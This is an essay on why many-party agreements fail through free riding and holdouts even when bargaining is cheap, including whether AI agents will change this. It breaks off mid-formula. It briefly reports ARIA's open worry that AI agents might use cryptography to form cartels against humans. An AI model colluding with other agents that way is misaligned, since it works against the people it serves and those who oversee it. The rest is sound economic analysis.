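# Free riders and holdouts in many-party agreements when negotiation is cheap

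## Cheap bargaining and three explanations for failed agreements

A many-party agreement is a bargain in which several states, firms or people each accept a limit or a burden for the sake of something they share, such as a fish stock, a stable climate or a safe technology. Such bargains often fail even when the parties have ample opportunity to talk. In August 2025, delegates from more than 180 countries left Geneva without a treaty on plastic pollution, after six rounds of negotiation since 2022. They had draft texts, interpreters, lawyers and a good knowledge of one another's positions, but could not agree on whether the treaty should limit plastic production.

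The reasons such talks fail matter more now that AI systems can search, translate, draft and negotiate for very little money. If talks fail because reaching a deal takes too much effort, these systems should lead to many more deals. But if they fail because some parties do better by staying out, breaking the terms or withholding a signature, cheaper negotiation doesn't change those incentives. AI developers face a version of this problem themselves, since each may cut back on safety because its rivals do.

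### A factory, a laundry and the Coase theorem

The idea that easy bargaining solves conflicts of this kind goes back to the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost". *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), a history of the idea and the disputes over it, gives the core of what economists now call the Coase theorem. If the parties are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. An efficient use is one that gives the parties the largest possible total gain.

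Suppose that smoke from a factory dirties the sheets of the laundry next door and costs the laundry £1,000 a week. A filter would stop the smoke and cost the factory £600 a week. Fitting it is efficient because it leaves the two businesses £400 a week better off in total. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the factory fits the filter, since the laundry would want at least £1,000 a week to put up with the smoke. If the law lets the factory smoke, the laundry can pay it to fit the filter. Any weekly sum between £600 and £1,000 leaves both better off, so they agree on, say, £800. The factory fits the filter in both cases, but who pays for it depends on the law.

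Now suppose the factory holds the right, and the meetings and lawyers needed for a deal cost the equivalent of £500 a week. Nobody bargains, because the deal would gain only £400, and the laundry goes on losing £1,000 a week to a problem that £600 would fix. If the cost of the deal falls to £50, the two sides sign. This is the whole case for cheap bargaining, and it is a good one when there are two parties who keep their word.

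According to Medema, Coase used the theorem as a convenient fiction on the way to his real subject, the costs of every way of coordinating people. In 1959, writing about radio frequencies, Coase had already acknowledged that large numbers of parties and poor information could make negotiation too expensive to attempt. Medema treats the theorem as a benchmark for identifying which of its assumptions fail in a real case. He warns against using it as a prediction or a policy tool, because no actual policy problem meets its assumptions.

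Two of those assumptions matter even in the street with one laundry. The factory could take the £800 and switch the filter off at night, so the laundry needs somebody to watch the chimney and a court to make the factory pay. The factory also knows what its filter costs, while the laundry can only guess. If the true cost is £800 and the laundry, believing it to be £600, offers £700 and treats every protest as a bluff, a deal worth £200 a week falls through. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side alone knows what an indivisible good is worth to it, no way of bargaining can in general bring about every worthwhile trade, so deals can fail even between skilled negotiators. Medema calls private information, and the bluffing and threats it makes possible, "deadly for the Coase theorem".

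### What counts as a cost

Whether these failures contradict the theorem depends on the meaning of "cost". Here, *bargaining cost* has the narrow sense, which covers the time, money and effort of finding the other parties, talking and drafting terms. *Transaction cost* in the wide sense also includes monitoring and enforcement, where enforcement is anything that makes a party lose more than it gains by staying out or breaking the terms. Many economists also include the cost of information.

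Medema shows that both senses of "transaction costs" cause problems for the Coase theorem. The theorem is false in the narrow sense, because people who can negotiate for free may still bluff, threaten or let others pay. In the widest sense, it is nearly true by definition. Douglas Allen, one of its defenders, insisted that transaction costs "must be those costs that cause the Coase theorem to not apply". Barry, Hatfield and Kominers argued in 2014 that a party who lets others pay is creating a "voluntary" transaction cost, which turns the best-known objection to the theorem into an instance of it.

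Medema answers the complaint that the Coase theorem is a tautology by saying that every provable theorem is one. This defends the theorem fairly well, but it does little to justify blaming transaction costs when a particular agreement fails. If transaction costs are defined in the widest sense, saying that they wrecked a treaty means only that the treaty would have been worth having and did not come about, and no evidence could show that something else was to blame. A world without such costs would also be very odd. Economists whom Medema cites argue that it would need no state and no law to protect property, and perhaps no bargaining either, since everyone would know everything about everyone else from the outset.

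In its narrow sense, the same diagnosis can be tested by whether parties agree more often and bind themselves to more when talking and drafting become cheaper but the stakes, penalties and voting rule stay the same. The effect could even be the reverse. Robert Cooter contrasted Coase's theorem with a "Hobbes theorem", in which the parties never agree how to divide the gains, and he thought the case for it was about as strong. Medema adds that free communication may make agreement less likely, because parties can use it to make threats as easily as offers.

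### Ten laundries

A laundry that bargains alone with the factory must pay to get clean air, but one of several laundries may get it without paying. In a street with ten laundries, each loses £100 a week to the smoke, the filter still costs £600, and the factory still has the right to smoke. If each laundry pays £60, each gains £40. If one declines, the other nine can cover the filter at about £67 each and still come out ahead, while the one that declined gains the full £100 because the air clears for the whole street. It is a *free rider*, a party that gains from what others provide without contributing. Every laundry has the same incentive to decline, and if enough of them do, the money falls short and the smoke stays.

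Stanislaw Wellisz raised this objection in 1964, and Medema quotes Baliga and Maskin as saying that even a diehard follower of Coase should accept it. The way out Baliga and Maskin identify is to exclude non-payers from the benefit, which a club can do to people who skip their dues but nobody can do with clean air. The objection does not depend on the cost of negotiating. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson made the point formally in 2000, for parties who negotiate at no cost and sign binding contracts.

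The reverse problem is the *holdout*, a party whose consent the deal needs and who withholds it to get better terms or to block the deal. Suppose each laundry has a right to clean air and the filter now costs £1,400. Every business can gain if the factory smokes and compensates the laundries, each of which would accept anything above £100. The factory needs all ten to sign. Nine sign for £110 each, or £990 in total. The tenth knows that the factory could pay it up to £410 before the filter became cheaper, so it asks for £400 and may well get it. If two laundries ask for £300 each, the total reaches £1,480 and the factory buys the filter instead, although paying all ten £110 would have left every business on the street better off.

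A free rider is happy for the deal to go ahead without it, whereas a holdout's refusal stops the deal for everyone. A party can also free ride after joining, so *participation* (joining an agreement) is distinct from *compliance* (doing what it requires). A laundry that never signs or pays fails to participate, while one that signs and then skips its payments fails to comply. A court can make the laundry that signed pay, but it can't make the other pay unless a law obliges everybody on the street to.

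### The claim that AI agents will make bargaining almost free

An AI agent is a program that acts on somebody's behalf with little supervision. Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes an ambitious case for what such agents could do to bargaining. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that trades all day according to their wishes. The agent of a family whose child has asthma quotes diesel trucks a fee for entering the street, and each truck's agent compares the fee with the price of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs a clear road to the hospital, all the agents drop their prices at once. Ten thousand residents can form a coalition against a factory in a nanosecond. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies.

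Krier counts enforcement among the costs that agents will cut. For contracts too small to take to court, he suggests reputation scores and automated escrow, in which software holds the money until both sides have performed. He still wants a state behind these tools. If the trucking company refuses to pay the fee, he writes, a court must have the power to make it pay, and he calls this role non-negotiable. He also accepts that nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign itself, offering only transparency and automated auditing as partial remedies, and that no bargain will restrain somebody who means to release a pathogen. These concessions matter more than their place late in the essay suggests. A treaty is a contract among sovereigns, so it lacks the guarantor he requires. A reader commenting on the essay's page at the Cosmos Institute doubted the scheme even within a state, since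 the owner of a stronger agent might cheat the payment system and bribe whoever came to enforce the rules.

A homeowner may demand an absurd price for consenting to a new building and block the deal for everyone. Krier's first answer to such holdouts is a voluntary bargaining club, in which each member privately enters the least they would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members have no reason to inflate their figures, because they all receive the same price and an inflated figure only risks losing the deal.

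Whether that holds depends on how the software sets the price, which he does not explain. If it offers everyone in the street with ten rights-holding laundries the highest figure entered, a laundry that enters £130 instead of its true £100 raises its own payment by £30, and its only risk is that the factory's limit is below £1,300. A price that no member's entry can change would remove the temptation to overstate, but a member who truly needs more than that price would still block the deal. And since the club is voluntary, a resident who expects to be the last to sign has good reason not to join.

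He also proposes charging people a recurring tax on the value they claim, so that a high claim raises their own tax, and making any coalition that vetoes a project reimburse the losses. Both remedies could work, but they rely on penalties and need an authority that can impose them on people who don't want to pay.

The essay does not use the term "free rider". Krier attributes his own unwillingness to fund the local park to the difficulty of finding his neighbours, stating terms and locking in a deal. But a park open to everyone is a textbook case of free riding. A resident who expects the others to pay has a reason to refuse, and an agent that served him faithfully would refuse too. The essay comes closest to the problem when it remarks that, during the pandemic, many people who wanted mask mandates on aeroplanes flew without masks because they saw little point in wearing one while others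 did not. Easier communication would hardly have changed their minds, and the mandate they wanted was a form of enforcement.

Economists make a more cautious version of the argument. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues written for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, lists the activities that make up transaction costs as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and observes that AI agents could do these at very low cost. It also expects agents to collapse the cost of "enforcing commitments", but its detailed discussion is mostly about search and matching in markets for jobs, houses and consumer goods. Its nearest example of a commitment is a job interview in which both sides bind their agents beforehand to ask every lawful question and pass on only the relevant answers. This binds software to a procedure but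 does not show how anyone would make an unwilling party pay.

Shahidi and colleagues do not mention free riders or holdouts, but they concede that individually sensible decisions to use an agent can add up to a bad result for everyone. When AI makes it almost effortless to tailor a job application, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. The paper expects platforms to respond by bringing costs back, for instance by charging for each post, and leaves the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. One of its observations about bargaining weakens the optimists' case, although the paper does not use it that way. Standard bargaining models assume that people settle because their time is scarce, but an agent's time is not scarce, so it can start earlier and keep going longer. A holdout with such an agent can therefore wait as easily as everyone else,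 and all sides are under less pressure to settle.

ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, has put nearly £50m behind a programme to build secure coordination between AI agents. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme's thesis, says AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding people to work with, negotiating with them and enforcing what was agreed, and borrows Krier's pollution fee as an example. The thesis treats secure coordination as something still to be built, and the funding is some evidence that enforcement costs have not yet collapsed. ARIA's main hope is the *credible commitment*, by which an agent binds itself to a future action in a way that others can verify, through cryptography or tamper-resistant hardware. ARIA admits that the cryptography is not yet practical for many uses and that the hardware, which is practical, gives weaker guarantees. It also accepts that digital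 methods will not suffice once agents deal with the physical world, where somebody has to know that a sensor reading is genuine. Verifying such measurements is most of the difficulty in a treaty on emissions or fish catches.

Some of the work is basic. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an early project in which Marro's team studies whether language-model agents that do not trust each other can design, negotiate and then follow rules for dealing with one another.

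ARIA doesn't name free riders or holdouts either. It lists as open worries that agents might use cryptography to form cartels against humans, and that nobody has settled who will decide the system-wide rules. The first version of its thesis, in November 2025, made "AI Game Theory" a core pillar of the research. The second, in February 2026, moved the topic to an appendix, although game theory studies why parties who could all gain from a deal fail to make one. Even complete success with credible commitments would address compliance but not participation, because a device that makes promises impossible to break has no effect on a party that declines to make one.

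### Three explanations and what each predicts

All three texts run together costs that need separating before anyone can say why a particular agreement failed. Three explanations are worth keeping apart.

According to the *bargaining-cost* explanation, the parties would gain from an agreement and would keep it, but they fail to reach one because finding one another, talking and drafting take too much time and money. Failures should then be more common where there are many parties, few staff and complicated terms. Making negotiation quicker and cheaper should lead to more agreements and deeper ones, meaning agreements that require the parties to do more beyond what they would have done anyway.

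If *free-riding* explains the failure, the parties may agree on a text easily. Each prefers that the others bear the burden, so they sign terms that require little, some stay out, and some who join fail to comply when the terms become burdensome. Their behavior should then depend on the penalties for staying out or cheating, and without penalties, extra rounds of talks should not help much. Cheaper drafting might well produce more treaties, but smoke, fish catches and emissions would change little.

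Explanations by *shares and vetoes* assume that the parties may want an agreement but disagree about who pays and who receives, and that one or more of them can block the outcome until they get their way. If so, we should see plenty of talk, long draft texts full of disputed passages, and deadlock. Success should depend on the decision rule and on side payments, meaning money or other benefits given in exchange for a party's consent. A consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no party formally objects, should make agreement harder because any member can hold out for better terms.

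| Explanation | Why the agreement fails | What one should observe | Effect of cheaper bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining cost | Finding parties, talking and drafting cost more than the deal would gain | Few talks, or talks that run out of time and money | More agreements, and deeper ones |
| Free riding | Each party gains by letting others bear the burden | Shallow texts that many sign; some parties stay out; behaviour follows penalties | More texts, little change in behaviour |
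| Shares and vetoes | Parties dispute the division of the gains, and some can block the deal | Plentiful talk and deadlock; results depend on the voting rule and side payments | Little change, or longer disputes |

Some of the predictions overlap, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. A shallow treaty can result from free riding or from a consensus rule that lets the least willing party set the terms, so shallowness alone does not show which was the cause. It helps to know whether the parties could have voted or gone ahead without the reluctant ones, and what happened when they did.

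Talking can also help by reassuring the parties, which has little to do with how much bargaining costs. In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate as long as it is confident that the others will, so a round of promises may be enough even if nothing binds anybody. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, so the same promises should count for much less. If cooperation improves after people talk, talking may have been too expensive before, or the parties may have needed reassurance and never had much reason to cheat. An experimenter can choose which game people play, but in a real negotiation the parties themselves may not be sure.

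## Why free and binding bargaining can still fail

Free riding and holding out can each prevent a worthwhile agreement even when negotiating is free and a court enforces every contract. Several economists have worked out when this happens and what would prevent it.

### Six farms and a flood wall

Whether free riding survives free bargaining depends on what "voluntary" means. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson divide a voluntary agreement into two stages. Each party first decides alone whether to attend the meeting. Those who attend then bargain at no cost and sign a binding contract. Dixit and Olson argue that earlier treatments of the theorem missed the first stage.

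Suppose six farms share a valley that floods. A wall would cost £10,000 and protect the whole valley, whoever paid for it, and each farm values that protection at £4,000. If only two farms attend a meeting to negotiate over it, the wall is worth £8,000 to them, so they don't build it. If three attend, it is worth £12,000 to them, so they build it and pay £3,333 each. Each farm's share falls as more attend, to £1,667 if all six do.

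Full attendance would give each farm a gain of £2,333, but it does not last. A farm that stays at home knows that the other five will build the wall anyway, and it gains the full £4,000. The same temptation exists when five or four attend. It disappears at three, because a farm that leaves a group of three brings the number down to two, the wall stays unbuilt, and the farm loses its £667. An outsider has no reason to join the three either, since it would pay £2,500 towards a wall it was getting for nothing. Attendance by exactly three farms is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no farm can do better by changing its own decision. It is also efficient, because the wall goes up. (Models of environmental treaties often end with about three members too, for different reasons.)

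There are 20 possible groups of three, and every farm would rather stay outside the group because an outsider gains six times as much as a member. The farms could talk beforehand, but each would use the talk to make excuses for not attending. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody attends, since a farm that attends alone changes nothing.

If nothing distinguishes the farms, it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which they all behave alike and each attends with the same probability, *p*. A farm will leave the matter to chance only if attending and staying at home are equally good. Attending pays when exactly two of the other five farms are there, because the third arrival gets the wall built and gains £667. When three or more others are there, the wall would go up anyway and attending only costs the farm its share. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss, in thousands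 of pounds, gives

10p²(1−p)³ × 2/3 = 10p³(1−p)² × 5/2 + 5p⁴(1−p) × 2 + p⁵ × 5/3

Writing *r* for p/(1−p), this simplifies to 4 = 15r + 6r² + r³. The only positive solution is r ≈ 0.242, so p ≈ 0.195. The gains and losses at that value do balance:

| Other farms attending | Probability | Effect of attending instead of staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 74.7% | none |
| 2 | 19.8% | gain of £667 |
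| 3 | 4.8% | loss of £2,500 |
| 4 | 0.6% | loss of £2,000 |
| 5 | 0.03% | loss of £1,667 |

The gain in the second row is worth about £132 on average, and the losses below it add up to the same amount.

The wall needs at least three of the six farms. If each farm attends with probability 0.195, there is a 27% chance that nobody attends, a 40% chance that one farm does and a 24% chance that two do. The wall therefore has about a 9% chance of being built, even though meetings are free and contracts are certain to be enforced. Each farm's expected gain is £217, less than a tenth of what it would gain if all six shared the cost.

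Larger groups do worse. If the same £10,000 wall protected twelve farms, it would be worth £48,000 to them in total, but *p* would fall to about 0.07 and the chance of a wall to about 5%. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (Healy, 2007) describes this as the general pattern in Dixit and Olson's game. However, participants who played the game in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) came closer to efficiency than the theory predicts.

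### What a small meeting cost does

Dixit and Olson also found that the efficient equilibrium is not robust to even very small transaction costs. In the valley, if three farms already knew that they were the ones who should attend, each could bear an attendance cost of up to £667. If the wall cost £12,000, they would gain nothing from building it, so any attendance cost would keep them from attending.

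The damage is greater when nobody knows who should attend. Suppose attending costs each farm a little in time and petrol. Once that cost passes about £30, less than 1% of what the wall is worth to a farm, attending is not worthwhile at any value of *p*. The only equilibrium in which the farms behave alike is then the one where they all stay at home, so the chance of a wall falls from 9% to zero.

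A fairer efficient outcome, in which all six farmers attend and pay equally, is fragile for another reason. All six would come if each believed that the others would go home and call a new meeting whenever anyone was missing. But suppose only five come. If they build now, each pays £2,000. If they call a new meeting and the sixth comes, each pays £1,667, a saving of £333. If another meeting would cost each of them more than £333, they will build now, and the sixth farmer, knowing this, will stay at home.

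If the others wait for the last party to join, each saves the total cost divided by n(n−1), where *n* is the number of parties. This saving shrinks quickly as the group grows. With 60 farms and a wall ten times as expensive, it is £28 each, and with 600 farms and a wall a hundred times as expensive, it is under £3. A large group can therefore hardly make a credible threat to wait for one absent member, unless meeting again is free.

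Dixit and Olson end by outlining "a kind of coercion that restores efficiency". The simplest version for the valley would be a rule that every farm must attend the meeting and accept its decision. Each farm would then gain £2,333, so all six would vote for the rule if their expected gain without it were £217 each.

### Why no scheme gets everybody to join

In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard described a procedure that leads self-interested people to pay for the efficient amount of a public good. Saijo and Yamato (2001), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, point out that this procedure and its successors assume that everyone takes part, and ask whether any procedure could make people want to take part.

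In their example, two people have 10 units each. Each can keep units or turn them, one for one, into a public good that both enjoy. Someone who keeps *x* units when the public good amounts to *y* gets a satisfaction of x^0.6 × y^0.4. If both take part in an efficient procedure that splits the cost evenly, each contributes 4 and keeps 6, so the public good is 8 and each gets a satisfaction of 6.73. If one stays out, the other still contributes 4, because that is the best she can do alone. The one who stayed out keeps all 10 units, enjoys a public good of 4, and gets 6.93.

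No procedure can keep both people in, because each would need at least 6.93 and their combined 20 units can't provide that. If x is a person's private units and y is the public good, a person with 2x + y = 20 gets at most 6.73, so a person who gets 6.93 must have 2x + y greater than 20. If that is true of both people, adding the two inequalities and halving the result shows that their private units and the public good total more than the 20 units they started with.

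Saijo and Yamato turn this into a theorem for two people. If a procedure always produces some outcome, uses no more than the people have, and lets a lone participant choose what is best for her, then not everyone will always want to join it. This holds whatever one assumes about how the players reach an equilibrium, and even if a person who stays out expects the worst outcome that the others might settle on. For three or more people, they prove a similar result for efficient procedures and show that asking for voluntary contributions also fails to make everyone always want to join. The theorem does not imply that everybody stays out, since in the example, if one person is certain to stay out, the other does better by taking part.

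A legal requirement to pay may not be enough either. Saijo and Yamato mention that the law required every family to pay a fee to Japan's public broadcaster, but many did not because there was practically no punishment.

### Staying out and buying in later

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that excluding those who don't pay does not always prevent free riding, because those who built something have a reason to sell access to it afterwards.

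Two families live on an island without electricity. A good cable is worth 24 to each family and costs 32, while a poor one is worth 20 to each and costs 25. Together the families gain 16 from the good cable and 15 from the poor one, so they should buy the good one and split the cost, gaining 8 each. One of the economists used to rent a house on such an island near Stockholm, where the other owner wanted a cable and the landlord did not want to help pay for it.

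Suppose family A refuses to contribute. Family B can buy a cable by itself and later charge A for a connection, and the two would then split the value of the connection equally. B ends up with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 if it buys the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 if it buys the poor one, so it buys the poor one. A pays 10 for a connection worth 20 and is left with 10, which is more than the 8 it would have had by cooperating from the start. B could threaten never to connect A, but once B has bought the cable, carrying out the threat would only lose it A's payment of 10.

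In their general model, a club of members pays for a facility and outsiders buy access later. If the club could commit to never selling access to outsiders, everybody would join and the facility would be as good as it should be. Since it can't, the result depends on the share of the value of access that outsiders keep when they buy in. Let *β* be that share, *n* the number of parties and *ε* a small fixed cost. The club then has 1 + √(n²(1−β)² + β² − ε)/β members, with the fraction rounded down, or *n* members if that is smaller. With ten parties and ε = 0.5, all ten join when outsiders keep half the value, seven join when they keep 60%, and only four join when they keep three-quarters. The facility's quality falls from 20 to 16.4 and then to 11.

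All this depends on a strong definition of "voluntary", which Ellingsen and Paltseva take from Dixit and Olson. A party can commit itself to ignoring every offer for as long as it likes, but it can't make offers of its own while it does so. They think the first half should be uncontroversial and call the second half more debatable. If a party profits from ignoring offers, faster and cheaper messages don't change that.

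Paltseva and Ellingsen later narrowed the claim in *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016). When there are only two parties, all the equilibria that meet their consistency condition are efficient, whether participation is compulsory or voluntary. The island example therefore depends on the details of the earlier model. But when participation is voluntary and there are more than two parties, there are still situations where all of these equilibria are inefficient.

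### The reply from repeated meetings

Okada (2022), *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, argues that everybody can end up joining an agreement even when the parties are free to stay away. In the model, the parties renegotiate any existing contract as long as someone is missing, and each time there is some chance that the talks stop for good. If that chance is small enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everybody joins at once. Even when the chance is larger, everybody joins within a finite number of rounds unless the talks stop first, provided that the parties respond only to the current state of the negotiation and do not choose at random.

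The best theoretical argument that cheap bargaining reduces free riding is that an outsider gains less by waiting if the others will keep reopening the terms. They are more likely to do so if talks cost nothing to resume.

The result fits some agreements better than others. Once three farms have built the flood wall, the outsiders are protected and there is nothing left to renegotiate. But a limit on fishing or emissions has to be kept every year, so the members can always threaten to loosen it. The result also assumes that contracts are binding and can include side payments. Talks may also stop for reasons other than their cost, such as a government falling or the fish running out.

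### When every signature counts

The economist Thomas Miceli's 2011 article "Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use" treats free riding and holding out as separate problems in the law of compulsory purchase. Free riding is a reason to pay for a road with taxes, which people have no right to refuse, and holding out is a reason to let the government buy the land for it without the owners' consent.

A holdout can stop a deal without acting strategically. Suppose a project costs each party 0.4 and goes ahead only if everyone agrees. Each party's value for the project is known only to that party and is independently and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A party agrees if its value is above 0.4, which happens with probability 0.6, so *n* parties all agree with probability 0.6ⁿ. This is 22% for three parties and 0.6% for ten.

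The project is worth doing far more often than that. The parties' total value exceeds the total cost 72% of the time with three parties and 86% with ten, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows, because the average value of 0.5 is more than the 0.4 each party would pay. Every refusal in this example is honest, because the parties who refuse would lose by paying.

Charging less to those who value the project less gives everybody a reason to claim a low value, and a scheme can prevent this only by giving those with high values a discount too. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a party with value *v* adds at most 2*v* − 1 to what the scheme can collect after these discounts. To raise 0.4 per head, the parties' values must therefore average at least 0.7 across approved projects. The best possible voluntary scheme meets this condition by approving only projects whose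 total value reaches a set threshold. With three parties, it approves 29% of projects. With ten, the threshold is about 6.7, and it approves only 3%.

In a large group, the average of many independent values is almost always close to 0.5, so the condition is almost never met. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved the general result in 1990. When values are private and anybody may refuse, the probability that a group provides a public good falls towards zero as the group grows, if the good's cost rises in proportion to the number of parties. This holds for every voluntary scheme, even if it is common knowledge that the good is worth its cost. The result depends on some parties valuing the good at less than their share of the cost. If everybody's value were known to be above 0.4, a proposal to split the cost equally would always pass.

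A majority vote removes most of the difficulty. If more than half of the parties could bind the rest to pay an equal share, ten parties would go ahead 63% of the time and a hundred parties about 97% of the time. However, the outvoted parties would each pay 0.4 for something worth less to them.

### Argentina's creditors

Sovereign debt shows both the problem and the majority remedy. No bankruptcy court can impose a settlement on a state and its creditors, so a government that can't pay has to ask its bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones worth less. Each bondholder would like the others to accept, because the government is then more likely to be able to pay the remaining bonds in full.

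Argentina defaulted on roughly $80 billion of bonds in December 2001. In 2005 it offered new bonds worth about 30 cents for each dollar it owed, and holders of about 76% of the debt accepted. A second offer in 2010 brought the total to about 93%. The remaining holders included investment funds, led by a subsidiary of Elliott Management, that had bought the defaulted bonds at a deep discount and sued for full payment.

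The funds were then free riders in the sense used here, since the exchange had gone ahead without them. A New York court made them holdouts in 2012, when Judge Thomas Griesa ordered Argentina not to pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid the funds. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014, and within weeks Argentina was in default again, this time on the new bonds. A new government settled in 2016 and paid the four leading funds about $4.65 billion, roughly three-quarters of what they claimed. The dispute had lasted most of fifteen years even though both sides had excellent lawyers, and a lack of opportunity to talk had little to do with it.

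A collective action clause is a term in a bond that lets a stated majority of holders, often 75% by value, change the terms for all of them. Such clauses had long been included in bonds under English law, and they became common in bonds under New York law after Mexico adopted one in 2003. Euro-area governments have had to include them since 2013. Older clauses count votes separately for each issue, so a fund can buy just over a quarter of a small issue and block the change there. Newer clauses, which spread after 2014, allow a single vote across all issues.

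Greece used both kinds of vote in its 2012 restructuring. Its parliament wrote a pooled vote into the bonds issued under Greek law, and about 97% of some €206 billion of debt ended up in the exchange. Most of the remaining €6 billion or so was in foreign-law bonds, whose holders voted issue by issue, and Greece kept paying them in full. When Argentina restructured again in 2020, holders of about 93.5% of its foreign-law bonds accepted the offer, almost the same share as in 2010, but this time collective action clauses raised the share exchanged to 99%.

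In a 2021 study of 23 bond restructurings since 1994, Chuck Fang, Julian Schumacher and Christoph Trebesch found that creditors hold out more when their losses are larger, and that collective action clauses reduce holdouts. Clauses with separate votes for each bond were not enough to ensure high participation, and in the study's simulations only a single vote pooled across all bonds came close to solving the problem. An earlier paper by Ran Bi, Marcos Chamon and Jeromin Zettelmeyer, "The Problem that Wasn't", found that most exchanges of the preceding years had closed quickly and with high participation, often without such clauses, so Argentina was an unusually bad case.

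Some economists worried that lenders would charge more for bonds whose terms a majority of bondholders could change. In 2003, Torbjörn Becker, Anthony Richards and Yunyong Thaicharoen found no such increase, but Barry Eichengreen and Ashoka Mody found one for less creditworthy borrowers. A clause allowing such changes binds investors because they accept it by buying the bond and because courts in New York and London will enforce it, so it cannot bind anyone who never bought the bond.

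### Where bargains of this kind have worked

*Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) collects cases of successful bargaining over pollution and similar harms. It begins with laboratory experiments in which the experimenter enforces the contracts. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer found in 1982 that 89.5% of decisions were efficient when everybody knew the payoffs and one person held the right to decide. Success was substantially lower when two people held the right jointly and information was limited. A later analysis that pooled many such experiments found that transaction costs and time limits make an efficient deal less likely, while talking face to face and having more information make it more likely. Bargaining costs therefore matter in small groups whose promises somebody enforces.

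Outside the laboratory, most of the substantial cases involve one organisation that acts for many people or deals with them one at a time. The French mineral-water company Vittel had too much nitrate running off the farms around its spring. It bought out some of the farms and signed separate long-term contracts with 26 farmers, who agreed to use as little nitrogen fertiliser as possible in return for an upfront payment and an annual fee. Some farmers never signed, but the company did not need every signature. An attempt to unionise the farmers failed because some preferred to act alone, and those who remained lost bargaining power as others signed. New York City similarly protected its drinking water by buying land or land-use restrictions across 100,000 acres of its watershed, which was cheaper than building new treatment plants.

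In Cheshire, Ohio, the power company American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in 2002, after residents worried about fly ash from its plant. It paid well above the market price, and the residents' lawyers had threatened to sue. Deryugina and colleagues find that, with one exception, the polluters who pay in their cases seem to do so to avoid a court order. When many victims have to pay a single polluter, free riding is a problem again. The city council of Santa Maria, California, dealt with it by taxing the residents near a foul-smelling cattle feedlot and using the money to pay the owner to close. Because the tax forced the residents to contribute, the owner could bargain with a single party.

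The number of parties matters even when they are all companies with money at stake. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied American oil fields where several firms drew on the same underground pool, so each had a reason to pump too fast. Four or five firms could negotiate an agreement among themselves. Ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and with more than twelve there was no agreement. Libecap and Wiggins attribute the last result to companies with enough influence to block state intervention. More firms also mean more meetings and drafts, so the counts alone don't show whether bargaining costs or free riding prevented private agreements. But the groups of ten to twelve were evidently able to meet and talk, since they agreed to ask for state intervention.

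Nobody records successful private bargains systematically, so Deryugina and colleagues cannot tell from their collection how common they are. A deal that all sides accept must leave them better off, but it may still be far from the best one available. The researchers consider bargaining mostly a complement to regulation, and see more scope for it between countries, where no higher authority can impose a tax.

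Their international cases had mixed results. From 1972, France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands agreed to pay a French state-owned potash mine to put less salt into the Rhine. The Netherlands, which suffered from the salt, covered 34% of the cost and France 30%. The talks were so bad-tempered that the Dutch at one point recalled their ambassador from Paris, but with only four governments involved, they could continue until there was a deal. Finland, with support from Norway and Sweden, spent a decade trying to pay for cleaner smelters in north-western Russia and failed, even though there were few parties and the money was available. Deryugina and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the chaos after the Soviet Union collapsed and partly to the difficulty of writing and enforcing contracts in Russia.

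## Treaties with no court above them

A flood-wall contract or a collective action clause works because a court will enforce it. Countries have no such court, and most treaties let a member leave after giving notice. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that the Coase theorem requires both clear rights and a third party to enforce the bargain, and that governments can at best arrange the rights. Iceland secured rights to the fish off its coast. Between 1930 and 1975 it moved its fishing limit from three miles to 200, and once other states accepted the claim it could keep foreign boats out. No country can keep others out of a share of the atmosphere, so an agreement to protect it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer complying with it to breaking it or leaving.

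### Why only three countries sign

Since the early 1990s, economists have studied such agreements with a model much like the flood-wall game, except that countries can contribute any amount. Each country gains *b* from every unit of pollution that any country cuts, and cutting *q* units costs it (c/2)q². Each country first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The model assumes that negotiating costs nothing and that members keep their word.

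Without a treaty, a country cuts b/c units, the point where one more unit would cost the country as much as it gains. The *k* members of a treaty count the gain to all of them, so each cuts *k* times as much. If we measure cuts in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c, an outsider cuts 1 and a member cuts *k*.

Now consider the country that would become member number *k*. Each of the k−1 others responds by cutting one more unit, which is worth k−1 to the newcomer. In return, the newcomer raises its own cut from 1 to *k*. This costs (k²−1)/2, of which it gets back k−1 as its own benefit from the extra cuts, so the net cost is (k−1)²/2. Joining pays only if

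k − 1 ≥ (k−1)²/2

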